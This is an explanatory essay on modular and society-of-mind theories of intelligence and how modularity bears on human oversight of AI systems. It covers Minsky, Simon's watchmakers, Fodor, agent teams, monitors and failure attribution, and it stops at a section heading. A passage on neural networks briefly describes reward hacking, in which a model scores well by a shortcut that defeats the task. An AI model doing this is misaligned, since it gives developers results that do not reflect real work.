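# Modular and society-of-mind theories of intelligence, and what they mean for overseeing AI systems

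## What it means for a mind or a machine to be built from parts

Modular theories of intelligence hold that a mind consists of many limited parts that work together, none of them intelligent in the way the whole is. The best known is the society of mind. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of artificial intelligence, summarized the idea in the prologue of *The Society of Mind* (1986): "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". Engineers now build many AI systems in a similar way, from sub-networks inside a single model, separate programs, or teams of language models that exchange messages.

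Whether intelligence divides into parts, in brains or in machines, is a separate question from whether dividing a machine into parts makes it easier for people to oversee, though people often confuse the two. The brain could be thoroughly modular and still be very hard to interpret, and an engineer could split a program into separate modules without learning anything about how intelligence works.

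### Modules

A module is a part of a system that does a distinct job and exchanges information or requests with the other parts through limited channels, called interfaces. Suppose a company's payroll office computes wages, and other departments can reach it only by pushing timesheets through a slot in the door. The payroll office is a module, and its interface is the slot together with the rules about what a timesheet must contain.

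Now suppose the payroll clerks can't look at anyone else's files. If a timesheet credits someone with forty hours, payroll pays for all forty, even if the personnel office has a record that the person was on leave. This is encapsulation, a module's inability to use information held elsewhere in the system. The standard example from psychology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) also uses, is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal. They still look unequal after you measure them, so your visual system apparently can't use what you know about their lengths.

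Near-decomposability is a looser idea, and it comes in degrees. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962) applied the term to systems whose parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. His example is also a building, but it involves heat rather than paperwork. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles in any one room are at roughly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

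In symbols, let Tᵢ be the temperature of cubicle i, and let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. If all the cubicles are the same size, then

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

The coefficient rᵢⱼ is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, at most a small number ε for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each room depends on the others only through their average temperatures. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

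That last result is a large part of the appeal of modular machines, since it would let an overseer take one reading per part and skip the rest. But it depends on ε being small, and even then, the weak links determine the temperature of every room after several days.

It also matters a great deal where the boundaries between modules are drawn. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. One made each step of the processing a module (read the lines, rearrange them, alphabetise, print). The other gave each module a design decision to hide from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. If a programmer later changes the storage format, every module in the first version has to change, because they all read the same tables, but only one module in the second version does. Yet Parnas pointed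 out that the two programs might be identical once assembled and running. The division was part of the plans that people worked from and wasn't needed to run the program.

Parnas treated a module as a "responsibility assignment". The expected benefits were that separate groups could work with little communication, that a programmer could change one module drastically without changing the others, and that people could study the system one module at a time. His only support for the last benefit was what he called a subjective judgment.

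### Networks, models and AI agents

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights bit by bit until the network's outputs on a set of examples are nearly right. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so a company can have all of a network's weights and still not know how it arrives at an answer.

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding that to the text and predicting again. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a program or another model grades it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade only approximates what the developers want, so a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

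Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made them much better at it. People can read this text, but it may not faithfully describe the computation behind the answer.

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a router that sends each piece of input to a few of them. Developers train the router together with the rest of the network. This design saves computation because most of the network is idle at any moment. The name is a bit misleading, since developers don't normally assign experts to human-defined subjects, and any specialisation emerges in training.

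An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a web browser and observing each result before taking the next step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a single agent when one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one loop, even if it also reviews its own work. An agent team is several AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages.

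### Where an AI system can divide

These definitions give three levels at which an AI system might have parts.

The lowest level is inside a single trained network. The designers may impose some structure, as in a mixture of experts, but most of it comes from training, and researchers have to look for any further boundaries between parts. The parts exchange long lists of numbers that a human reader can't understand without further analysis.

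The next level is between separately built components, such as a search program, a language model and a filter that screens its answers. Engineers set the boundaries between these components and can record what passes across them. But the origins of a single component can be hard to trace. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the way AI components combine to a blended soup, because when developers make a new model out of earlier ones, different sets of earlier models could have produced the same behaviour, and nobody can work out from the result what each one contributed. So a clear division of work between companies doesn't guarantee that the product they ship has separate parts inside it.

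At the top level, AI agents exchange messages, usually in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts. The agents can work separately and have their results pooled at the end, talk to one another directly, report to an orchestrator (an agent that assigns subtasks and collects the results), or combine the last two. People can read the messages, which is a great advantage, but messages also lose information. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one running record, while a team has to compress that record into the messages its members send each other.

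The levels can be confusing because a system may be divided into parts at one level but not at another. Sixteen copies of one model are a team of sixteen at the level of messages, but they all have the same weights, so they may well tend to make the same mistakes. The line between the upper two levels is also unclear in practice. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a set of tests for tracing failures in agent systems, treats the planning and tool-use modules within a single agent the same way as separate agents.

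### From Pandemonium to agent teams

An early machine design of this kind was Pandemonium, a model of pattern recognition. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge presented it at a symposium in November 1958, according to History of Information's *Selfridge's Model for Learning and Adaptation to a Complex Environment*. Selfridge called its parts demons. Each low-level demon responds to a simple feature of an image, such as a line or a curve. Above these, each letter has its own demon, which "shouts" louder the more of its letter's features are present, and a decision demon at the top picks the loudest. When the image is an "m", the demon for "n" shouts too, because an "n" also has lines and curves, according to an account in Gizmodo. The system reaches its answer by comparing the demons, so no single demon below the top has to be right.

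Selfridge (1959) justified the design in *Pandemonium* on the grounds that handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and that "it is easier to modify an assembly of quasi-independent modules" than a machine in which everything interacts at once. The claim that modular machines are easier to correct is therefore about as old as modular AI, though it was then an expectation about a model on paper.

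Simon's account of near-decomposability followed in 1962. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on encapsulated modules while general reasoning does not. Minsky's book appeared in 1986, and around the same time the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building robots from layers of simple behaviours, with no central planner. Forty years later, the parts are language models, and *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor set swarms of agents to write SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that by the autumn both OpenAI and Anthropic offered built-in teams in which a lead agent hands out subtasks and combines the results. In one example, sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude built a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code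 into instructions a machine can run (Rijo, *Agent team*, 2026).

The word "agent" has changed its meaning since Minsky's book. The book's glossary defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, even if groups of agents produce phenomena that are much harder to understand. An agency is a group of these parts, viewed in terms of what they can accomplish as a unit. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* compares the scale of an agent to that of a typical component of a computer program. The term "mental agent" helps avoid confusion with AI agents. An AI agent can hold a conversation and debug software, so in Minsky's terms it would be a whole society. Results about teams of AI agents therefore bear on how to divide work among capable systems, and only indirectly on whether mindless parts can add up to a mind.

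### What overseers have to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. The two basic processes of oversight are monitoring, which means knowing what the system is doing, and intervention, which means being able to change it. A finer division helps in judging modular designs. Overseers need to understand how a system works, predict what it will do, correct it when it goes wrong, and assign responsibility for what it does. Understanding and prediction belong to monitoring, and correction is intervention. Responsibility is easy to overlook. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two official overseers.

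Dividing a system into modules can make errors easier to repair, but it can also let people who use a module without studying its insides treat its harms as someone else's responsibility. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reviews earlier software research suggesting that modular programs are easier to repair once someone finds an error, although the evidence is mixed and too many small modules can create errors at the interfaces. The paper also reports interviews with 27 AI engineers, one of whom had assembled machine-translation demos from existing open-source components. This engineer accepted that translations might be biased, but hadn't built the underlying framework, didn't see fixing the bias as part of the job, and expected the next engineer to know about it. The engineer thought "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed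 the service.

When an AI agent mishandles a single request, what needs correcting can differ from who is responsible. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of an AI agent system, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks the agent to organise project materials and send an update. The agent sends confidential material to the wrong group. The fault might lie with the vague instruction, the agent's planning, the plugin that fetched the documents or the settings that allowed the message to be sent.

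Engineers do part of this through failure attribution, which means finding which part of a system caused a failure and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it two steps later, the paper attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then.

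That rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, but an injured person can't use it to decide whom to sue. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests borrowing from company law, which holds a firm liable as one entity without requiring anyone to apportion the harm among its employees. If that worked for agent teams, people could assign responsibility without first solving the technical problem, though they would still have to solve it to prevent the same harm from happening again.

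### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about modularity rest on very different kinds of support. One kind is argument, which works out what would follow if certain things were true. An argument can expose a hidden assumption or show that a design might have some advantage, as Parnas did with two versions of one small program, but it can't establish how often real systems are like the example.

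Simon could cite a proof that any system with a nearly decomposable table of coefficients has the two properties of the office building. The proof assumes such a table, so applying it to a brain or a neural network requires checking that the brain or network has one.

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets, changing only the model and how the agents were organised, so they could attribute differences in performance to those two factors. The results cover six sets of tasks and the models of the time, and it is unclear how far they apply to other tasks or stronger models.

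Observing systems in use reveals what a laboratory leaves out, such as deadlines, customers and the temptation to leave a problem to the next team. Widder and Nafus found that engineers at quite different points in the chain placed responsibility elsewhere. They interviewed 27 people, some recruited through existing contacts, and had no comparison group of engineers who built everything themselves, so they couldn't show how common the attitude is or how much of it modularity causes.

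## Minsky's society of mind and how it was meant to work

Minsky's theory grew out of a robotics project that he began in the late 1960s with the mathematician Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT, and their students. They set out to connect a camera, a computer and a mechanical hand into a machine that could look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names such as See, Grasp and Move. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes Minsky's recollection that no single method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely work out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

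This clashed with the usual view of problem-solving programs. Allen Newell, another founder of AI, wrote in 1962 that the problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net" like an explorer in the countryside, carrying a single context with it. In such a program, one process does all the work and keeps one record of its information and goals. In Minsky and Papert's experience, seeing and grasping produced too many subtasks for a single process to handle.

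Minsky and Papert couldn't find one method that worked for the robot. This didn't prove that none exists, but it shaped their later work. They began discussing societies of mind in the early 1970s and drafted a book together, then abandoned it because the ideas weren't mature enough. Papert turned to education, and Minsky carried on alone until the book came out in 1986.

### Builder

*The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986) begins with a child stacking blocks. An agency called Builder makes the towers by choosing a place to start, adding blocks and deciding when the tower is high enough. Add handles the second job by activating Find, Get and Put. Find relies on See, Get on Grasp and Move, and Put on Move and Release. Each of these needs further mental agents, and there are soon too many to fit in a diagram.

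In the part of the book that begins with *The World of Blocks*, Minsky says that the theorist must check at every step that none of the parts is itself intelligent, and must replace any part that does something complicated with a group of parts that do simpler things. Otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. The agent See is too complicated to be a single part, because it has to recognise blocks in changing light and when other things partly cover them, so it needs a large society of its own.

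Someone watching Builder from outside would say that it knows how to build a tower, but someone who looks inside finds only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky compares these two perspectives to a driver's and a mechanic's views of a steering wheel. The driver can predict where the car will go by treating the wheel as something that changes its direction, without caring how. To repair the steering, the mechanic has to treat the wheel as one part among many, which turns a shaft that turns a gear that pulls a rod.

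The parts of Builder are also hard to keep separate. Find might pick a block that is holding up the tower, since it is a block in plain view, and Grasp would then pull it out. To avoid this, Find has to take Builder's goal into account, so it can't be fully encapsulated. Minsky raises this problem himself, and many of the mechanisms in the rest of the book exist to get the right information to parts that are too simple to request it.

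### Memories, goals and managers

The theory's basic unit of memory is the K-line, short for "knowledge-line". When you solve a problem, a K-line attaches to the mental agents active at the time. Activating the K-line later turns those agents on again and puts you in roughly the state of mind you were in when you solved the problem. *K-Lines* illustrates this with a bicycle repair. You smear your hands with red paint before you start, so every tool you use ends up with red marks, and next time you take out all the red tools in advance. But a wrench you tried that didn't fit also gets painted, so Minsky concedes that K-lines would need cleverer rules about which agents to attach to.

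The *Glossary and Bibliography* makes the simplifying assumption that every mental agent is either completely on or completely off. A state of mind is then just the set S of agents that are on, and a K-line stores some subset K of it. If the mind is later in a different state S′, activating the K-line has the immediate effect

S′ → S′ ∪ K

after which the newly active agents may turn others on or off. Nothing in K describes the earlier state. For this reason, *Mental States and Dispositions* argues, people find it easier to recollect a feeling than to say what took place. A K-line can rearouse a huge number of agents at once, but a description would have to squeeze all that activity into a few words.

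A polyneme is a K-line that has a different effect in each of several agencies. The polyneme for "apple" spreads the word's meaning across the mind by arousing a certain colour in the colour agency, a shape in the shape agency and a taste in the taste agency. It also brings to mind what apples cost and where to find them.

A frame handles more structured knowledge. Muco (2015), in the course slides *The Society of Mind*, compares it to an application form with most of its blanks already filled in with default assumptions. Minsky (1980), in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, gives the example of a person sitting on a chair that is completely hidden from view. You assume the chair is there and don't notice that you haven't seen it. If the scene is a park, you assume a bench. If the arm of an armchair then comes into view, you replace the bench with an armchair, and the change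 is too quick to notice because related frames share the same blanks.

None of this gives Builder a goal. Builder as first described contains no picture of a tower, and *Intentions* compares it to a rolling ball, which also has no goal. Goals come from difference-engines. According to *Difference-Engines*, such a machine must contain a description of the desired situation and subagents that are aroused by differences between that description and the actual situation. Each subagent acts to reduce the difference that aroused it. If Builder's description is a tower of three blocks and there are only two, the difference activates Add. Minsky took this method from a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that worked as a single problem-solver, and proposed using it at every level of the mind.

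Papert's principle holds that many steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills that a person already has. Suppose someone pours a drink from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, and a child has to judge whether there is now more. A mental agent called Tall favours "more" and one called Thin favours "less". Always giving one of them priority leads to mistakes. In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) leaves both agents unchanged and adds an administrator called Appearance, which signals "more" when only Tall is active and "less" when only Thin is active. When both are active, Appearance gives no signal and another agency decides.

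The principle of non-compromise covers conflicts in general. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, using the book's wording, states that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors. *Conflict* gives the example of Wrecker, a mental agent that knocks down towers and may be ready to smash one that Builder is still building. If both serve a larger agency for play and the dispute drags on, an agency for eating might take over. Singh describes a gentler version, in which a manager responds to the conflict by bringing in a third agent that approaches the problem differently. Either way, supervision takes very little work, because the higher level only has to detect that its subordinates disagree, not what they disagree about.

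### Signals without a shared language

In the 1970s other researchers at MIT were already building programs out of parts that exchange messages, but Minsky and Papert thought most mental agents would be too simple to understand a message. *Communication Among Agents* uses the example of putting an apple into a pail. A person would say "get an apple", but the agent Get can't interpret that. It only turns on Find and Grasp at the proper time. The low-level parts that look for the apple and grasp it need its shape and location, which they draw from a short-term memory that already holds them. Minsky compares this to pronouns, since after "look for an apple" it is enough to say "grasp it".

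Agencies can also communicate over a shared bundle of wires. A sender turns on a random selection of the wires, and receivers gradually learn what tends to follow from each pattern. Singh credits the scheme to Calvin Mooers. A little arithmetic shows why it could work. With 100 wires and 10 wires to a pattern, the number of possible patterns is

C(100, 10) ≈ 17 trillion

If three patterns are on the bundle at once, at most 30 wires are active. The chance that a fourth, unrelated pattern lies entirely within those 30 is at most C(30, 10) / C(100, 10), or less than two in a million. So a bundle of 100 wires can carry several signals at once with little confusion, even though nobody has assigned a meaning to any wire.

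An outsider would have trouble interpreting the signals between agents. A complete recording would show which wires were active and when, but not what the signals meant, because a pattern's effect depends on what each receiver has learned, and that differs between receivers. In *Internal Communication*, Minsky argues that translation gets harder as the parts get smaller. A translator between two human languages has to choose among the many meanings of each word, but two tiny agents may have no meanings in common. He thinks the mind's own higher agencies face the same obstacle, and that this is why people can't explain how they balance on a bicycle.

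Even a correctly decoded signal could mislead an observer. Minsky calls it "exploitation" when one agency uses another without understanding how it works, and the *Glossary and Bibliography* describes this as the most usual relationship among agencies. Muco's slides summarise Minsky's example of a professor who is trying to work but getting sleepy. The agency for work has no direct way to hold off sleep, so it uses a fantasy to arouse anger, which keeps the professor awake. An observer who detected the anger and took it at face value would have identified the signal correctly but misunderstood its purpose.

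But outsiders have some advantages over the parts of a mind. An engineer who had built the society as a program could activate one wire at a time, record what every receiver did, then reset everything and try again. Each agent is also, by definition, simple enough to understand by itself. Under this theory, we are therefore unlikely to understand a mind by listening in on it. Experiments are somewhat more promising, though the number of interactions to test would be enormous.

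### Suppressors, censors and B-brains

Minsky also thought that minds need internal oversight. In the 1980 paper on jokes, he argues that common-sense reasoning is unreliable and has no general fix, so each person has to build up a private collection of safeguards against mistakes they have made before.

Some of these safeguards are suppressors, which *Suppressors* describes as waiting until a bad idea has occurred, then blocking the corresponding action until the mind comes up with an alternative. A censor intervenes earlier, in the states of mind that usually lead to the idea. With the child's tower, a suppressor would stop the hand just before it pulled out a supporting block, while a censor would steer Find toward another block. To learn to do this, a censor needs a short-term memory of what came just before the mistake and a long-term memory to store that record. Minsky compares this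 to hearing a joke one already knows, which a censor recognises from the situation and a suppressor only at the punch line.

*Censors* explains that censors save time but can require a lot of memory. Any unwanted state can be reached in many ways, and the number grows the further back one looks. If each state of mind can follow from b others, a censor that acts d steps ahead may have to recognise as many as bᵈ states. With b = 10, that means ten states at one step and a million at six. Minsky concludes that knowing what might go wrong isn't enough to solve a complex problem, and that a positive plan is also necessary. Censors can also interfere with planning, because an early sketch of a plan is full of small defects that would set them off. The mind therefore has to suppress its censors at that stage.

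Censors are also nearly impossible to observe. A suppressor stops an idea after it has occurred, which leaves something to notice, but a censor that acts in time prevents the idea from occurring, so introspection finds nothing. Minsky suspected that psychologists had overlooked censors for this reason and that censors and similar agents make up large portions of the mind. This is hard to check because censors are so hard to observe, but if he was right, even a perfect transcript of someone's thoughts would lack much of what controlled them.

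*B-Brains* adds a last, more general kind of internal oversight by dividing the brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on what happens inside the A-brain. Minsky lists faults that B might learn to recognise, such as A repeating itself, seeming confused, getting lost in detail or not being specific enough. B can do this without knowing A's goals, much as a management consultant can spot a bad strategy without mastering the client's profession.

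Suppose the child has only two blocks, one on top of the other, and wants a tower of three. Find picks the lower block, Get pulls it out, and the upper one drops to the table. Put then places the loose block on top. The tower is still only two blocks high, so Add turns on Find and the cycle starts over. B has no access to the blocks. It only receives a record of which agents in A are active, and that record keeps repeating Find, Get, Put and the height check. After the third round, B suppresses Find. Builder can't continue, so some other agency takes control and perhaps sends the child to ask a parent for another block. B can detect the repetition but has no information about blocks or parents, so A must already contain an agency that can try something better.

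Minsky illustrates how this goes wrong with a person adding up a long column of numbers. The same few agents run in turn over and over, so B may classify A as stuck and interfere. He suggests this is why someone used to more variety finds such work boring.

The false alarm occurs because B sees only part of the situation. Let xₜ be the complete situation at step t, including A's internal state and its surroundings, and suppose that each situation fully determines the next. If xₜ₊ₚ = xₜ for some number of steps p, then A will loop forever. But B sees only yₜ = g(xₜ), and a repetition in y doesn't imply a repetition in x. While A adds the column, the running total changes on every line, but B doesn't see it. Letting B see the total would remove this false alarm. But then a child who counted each failed attempt at the tower would also seem to be making progress, because the count would keep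 changing. To tell useful changes from useless ones, B would need information about A's goal, and the design's appeal was that B could work without it.

All the faults on Minsky's list concern how A works, so an A-brain that calmly and efficiently did something harmful would show none of them. Minsky also warned that the entire system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely. He suggested adding a C-brain to watch the B-brain, and so on, but gave no rule for how many levels are enough.

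### What people built from it

Few people have tried to build much of this, partly because of how Minsky presented it. He admits in the prologue that the ideas don't run in a straight line and that he left them "tied in tangled webs". Singh found the mechanical parts of the theory scattered through the text and pulled together only in the glossary. Minsky concedes there that nobody had yet simulated the book's theories, partly because older computers were too weak and partly because the theories "are not specified clearly enough".

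Singh's 2003 survey mentions some partial attempts to implement the theory. Pattie Maes built a planning system out of distributed agents, directly inspired by the book. Robert Hearn used polynemes and several kinds of frame to control a simulated robot, then built on that work to design a programming language with K-lines as its basic element. The K-line theory also led to derivational analogy, a technique in which a program stores the whole search that led to a solution, including the failed branches, and replays it on a similar problem. This was useful, but it was only one mechanism out of dozens. Singh notes that Soar, Newell's design for a general problem solver, went through a series of implementations while Minsky's theory went through none, which he blames on the many details Minsky left for others to fill in.

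Language models have revived the idea. Some researchers have named groups of debating models after Minsky's book. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes the humanoid robot ALTER3 as a practical realisation of the theory. More than twenty modules run on the robot at the same time, with no central loop to schedule them. Many of them use a commercial language model for their reasoning. One module summarises recent memories, one predicts what will happen next in the camera image, and three hold a running conversation among themselves. The modules coordinate through messages and a shared store of text. A higher layer, which resembles a B-brain, writes reports on the state of the other modules, and a further module uses the reports to rewrite those modules' instructions.

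The team exhibited ALTER3 at the 2025 Venice architecture biennale and recorded about 14 hours of its activity. Several modules switched on and off in response to the reports and to stored memories. One of the three conversing modules suggested juggling flaming torches to hold people's attention, and the suggestion turned up in the autobiography that another module was writing for the robot. Maruyama and colleagues say that the system stayed coherent over long periods, but their evidence is a plot of module activity and some sample texts. They didn't run a single model with the same memories for comparison, so their results can't show what the division into modules contributed.

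ALTER3 is also a strange test of Minsky's theory, because a part that consults a language model is closer to a whole society than to a mental agent. Under Minsky's rule about the chess-playing machine, the designers should break such a part down further. ALTER3's modules also share a language, English, so the robot avoids the communication problem that Minsky spent much of the book trying to solve.

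### Whether the theory predicts anything

Critics object that the theory can explain almost any behaviour after the fact but predicts very little. The blog essay *minsky society of mind at 40* (2026) counts 270 short essays in the book and no experiments, equations or data, and reports that reviewers in 1991 read it as philosophy. For example, if someone gets bored while adding up a column of numbers, the B-brain has interfered, and if someone else adds happily for an hour, something must have suppressed the B-brain. The theory fits both outcomes equally well because it doesn't specify how many repetitions set off a B-brain or how strong a suppressor has to be.

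Minsky had answered this criticism before the book appeared. In a 1977 paper that Singh quotes, he argued that precise details are useless if machines built from them can't think, and that there were too few ideas about the mind's overall organisation. In the prologue, he adds that the book's tangle may reflect the mind itself, since much of the mind's power seems to come from the messy ways its agents connect. Singh, then working with Minsky, thought the theory was ahead of its time. Few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s had the breadth to take on vision, language, learning and reasoning together, and the field had split into dozens of specialties.

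Singh's reply reasonably explains why so few people built societies of mind, but it gives no reason to believe that the mind is one. Minsky's reply is better, because people can judge a source of designs by whether the designs work, and derivational analogy worked. But such successes support the theory only one mechanism at a time. Minsky's larger claim was that thousands of these mechanisms, none of them intelligent on its own, add up to intelligence, and nobody has yet built enough of the society to test that.

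## Philosophical and theoretical arguments for and against modular minds

The case for modular minds depends heavily on argument because there is no working society of mind to test. Much of that argument goes back to a story about two watchmakers.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts and keep getting phone calls from customers. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the sub-assembly he is working on.

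Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker is adding any one part, and let E(n) be the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n parts. To finish n parts, you first have to finish n − 1 and then add one more, and with probability p that last step fails and you start over. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n)

and, starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

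Tempus needs E(1000) steps. Hora completes 111 assemblies of ten (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which takes 111 × E(10) steps. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as Hora, who needs about 1,174.

Simon's own figure was 4,000. Most of the difference comes from his simplifying assumption that each of Hora's attempts at a sub-assembly takes five steps, which is about right only for interrupted attempts. Nine attempts in ten succeed and take the full ten steps, so the average is about 9.6. Correcting this roughly halves the ratio.

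That correction hardly affects the argument. The interruption rate affects it a great deal:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

In the last row Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora's design takes 1,110 joining steps even when nobody phones. Building in modules adds steps but limits how much work a disturbance can undo, so it's only worthwhile if disturbances are common relative to the size of the thing being built.

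Simon used the story to explain why so much of nature consists of parts within parts:

1. Complex systems form step by step, while disturbances keep breaking up unstable combinations.
2. Under those conditions, systems with stable sub-assemblies form much faster than systems without them.
3. A system that would take too long to form never appears.
4. So most of the complex systems we find will consist of sub-assemblies.

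No designer is necessary, since stable combinations simply last longer. Simon admitted that his assumptions weren't realistic, though he thought they understated the advantage.

The argument's weakness is that it covers how a mind gets built but not how it runs. A sub-assembly that is stable on its own may interact strongly with the other parts once it is in the watch. Simon needed a further argument, about bonds, to show that stable parts interact weakly. In a water molecule, the hydrogen and oxygen atoms use up their capacity for strong bonds on each other, so only weaker forces act between neighbouring molecules. It's doubtful that neurons work like this. Simon himself remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow "very specific strong interactions at great distances".

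Simon also acknowledged that very few of the systems one can imagine are nearly decomposable, although he thought that many of those in nature are. In his economic example, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he had to treat consumption as an exception. A mind could likewise have many fairly separate parts and one that interacts with all the others. Fodor reached a similar view two decades later through different reasoning.

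### Fodor's divided mind

Fodor's 1983 book listed nine marks of a module, each of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A module handles one narrow kind of input, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. It runs automatically, so you can't hear your own language as mere noise. It is fast, typically taking half a second or less, and its intermediate steps are hidden from consciousness. Its outputs are shallow, which roughly means that vision might deliver "dog" or "chair" but not "proton". It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The most important mark is encapsulation, which is close to essential, although a system can lack some of the marks and still count as a module.

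Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, explained the modularity of perception by comparing it with reflexes and with thought. If a trusted friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink, however certain you are that the friend would never hurt you. A chess move, by contrast, depends on whether you want to win, what you know about openings, and what you think your opponent expects. Fodor placed perception between the two. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the visual system has to add information to settle on one. But the Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that it can use only some of your background knowledge. Fodor thought this made evolutionary sense, because animals that see what they expect or want to see are more likely to die.

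The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that perceptual systems are much less isolated than this. If you watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", you hear "da". A defender of Fodor can say that a single speech module uses both eyes and ears. But people who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes, and it's hard to think of a narrow module that would handle both. Context also affects the sounds people hear. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence is about an axle and "peel" if it's about an orange.

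Fodor had set three conditions for a genuine counterexample. The information must come from outside the module's own store, it must change the perception and not just a later judgment, and the system it affects must be the one that normally produces the perception, not a backup for bad signals. The cough might fail the last condition, since it makes the signal bad. Each condition is reasonable, but together they give a defender of modularity grounds to dismiss almost any apparent counterexample.

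Experimenters can sometimes test whether something affects perception or only judgment. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. When later experimenters told people to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared, so the effort had probably influenced their judgment and not their sight. The claim that every perceptual system is strictly encapsulated is probably too strong, but much of perception seems to be unaffected by much of what people believe.

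Fodor's other claim was that thinking isn't modular at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. Any fact a person knows could turn out to bear on any belief.
2. How well a belief is supported also depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on which conclusion would leave them simplest.
3. An encapsulated system can't draw on all those facts or assess the whole.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
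5. So whatever forms our beliefs is not a module.

His model was science, where botany could constrain astronomy if somebody spotted the connection. The same is true of everyday reasoning. Suppose post is piling up in your neighbour's letterbox and you conclude that she has gone on holiday. Then you remember her saying that she had hurt her knee, and that the letterbox is at the end of a long drive. She may be at home but unable to walk that far. There would be no reason to store facts about knees in a module for working out who is on holiday, so the module would miss this explanation.

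An example from Simon's paper helps explain why this sort of reasoning is so hard to mechanise. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Trying combinations blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, you can set them one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts. But if the best set of beliefs is the one that is simplest overall, you can't test beliefs one at a time, because whether each one belongs depends on the others.

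Fodor proposed a half-joking "law" that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it". Simon had already made a similar point about complex systems in general: if some don't divide into parts, we may fail to understand them or even to notice them. He left open whether we understand the world because it comes in parts, or whether it only seems to because we miss whatever doesn't, though he thought the first was at least half the truth. We should therefore be careful about what we infer from the successes of modular psychology. Researchers have made more progress on vision than on thought, as we would expect if only some of the mind is modular and that part is the easiest to study.

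The comparison with science is the weakest part of Fodor's argument. Science involves thousands of people working over decades, while one person making a quick decision often overlooks relevant facts. But the argument can hold even if human belief is less open than science, because it only requires that facts from unrelated subjects can sometimes matter, and the neighbour's knee is an ordinary example. So I think Fodor's conclusion holds for modules in his own strict sense, but it doesn't apply to looser kinds of module.

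### Massive modularity

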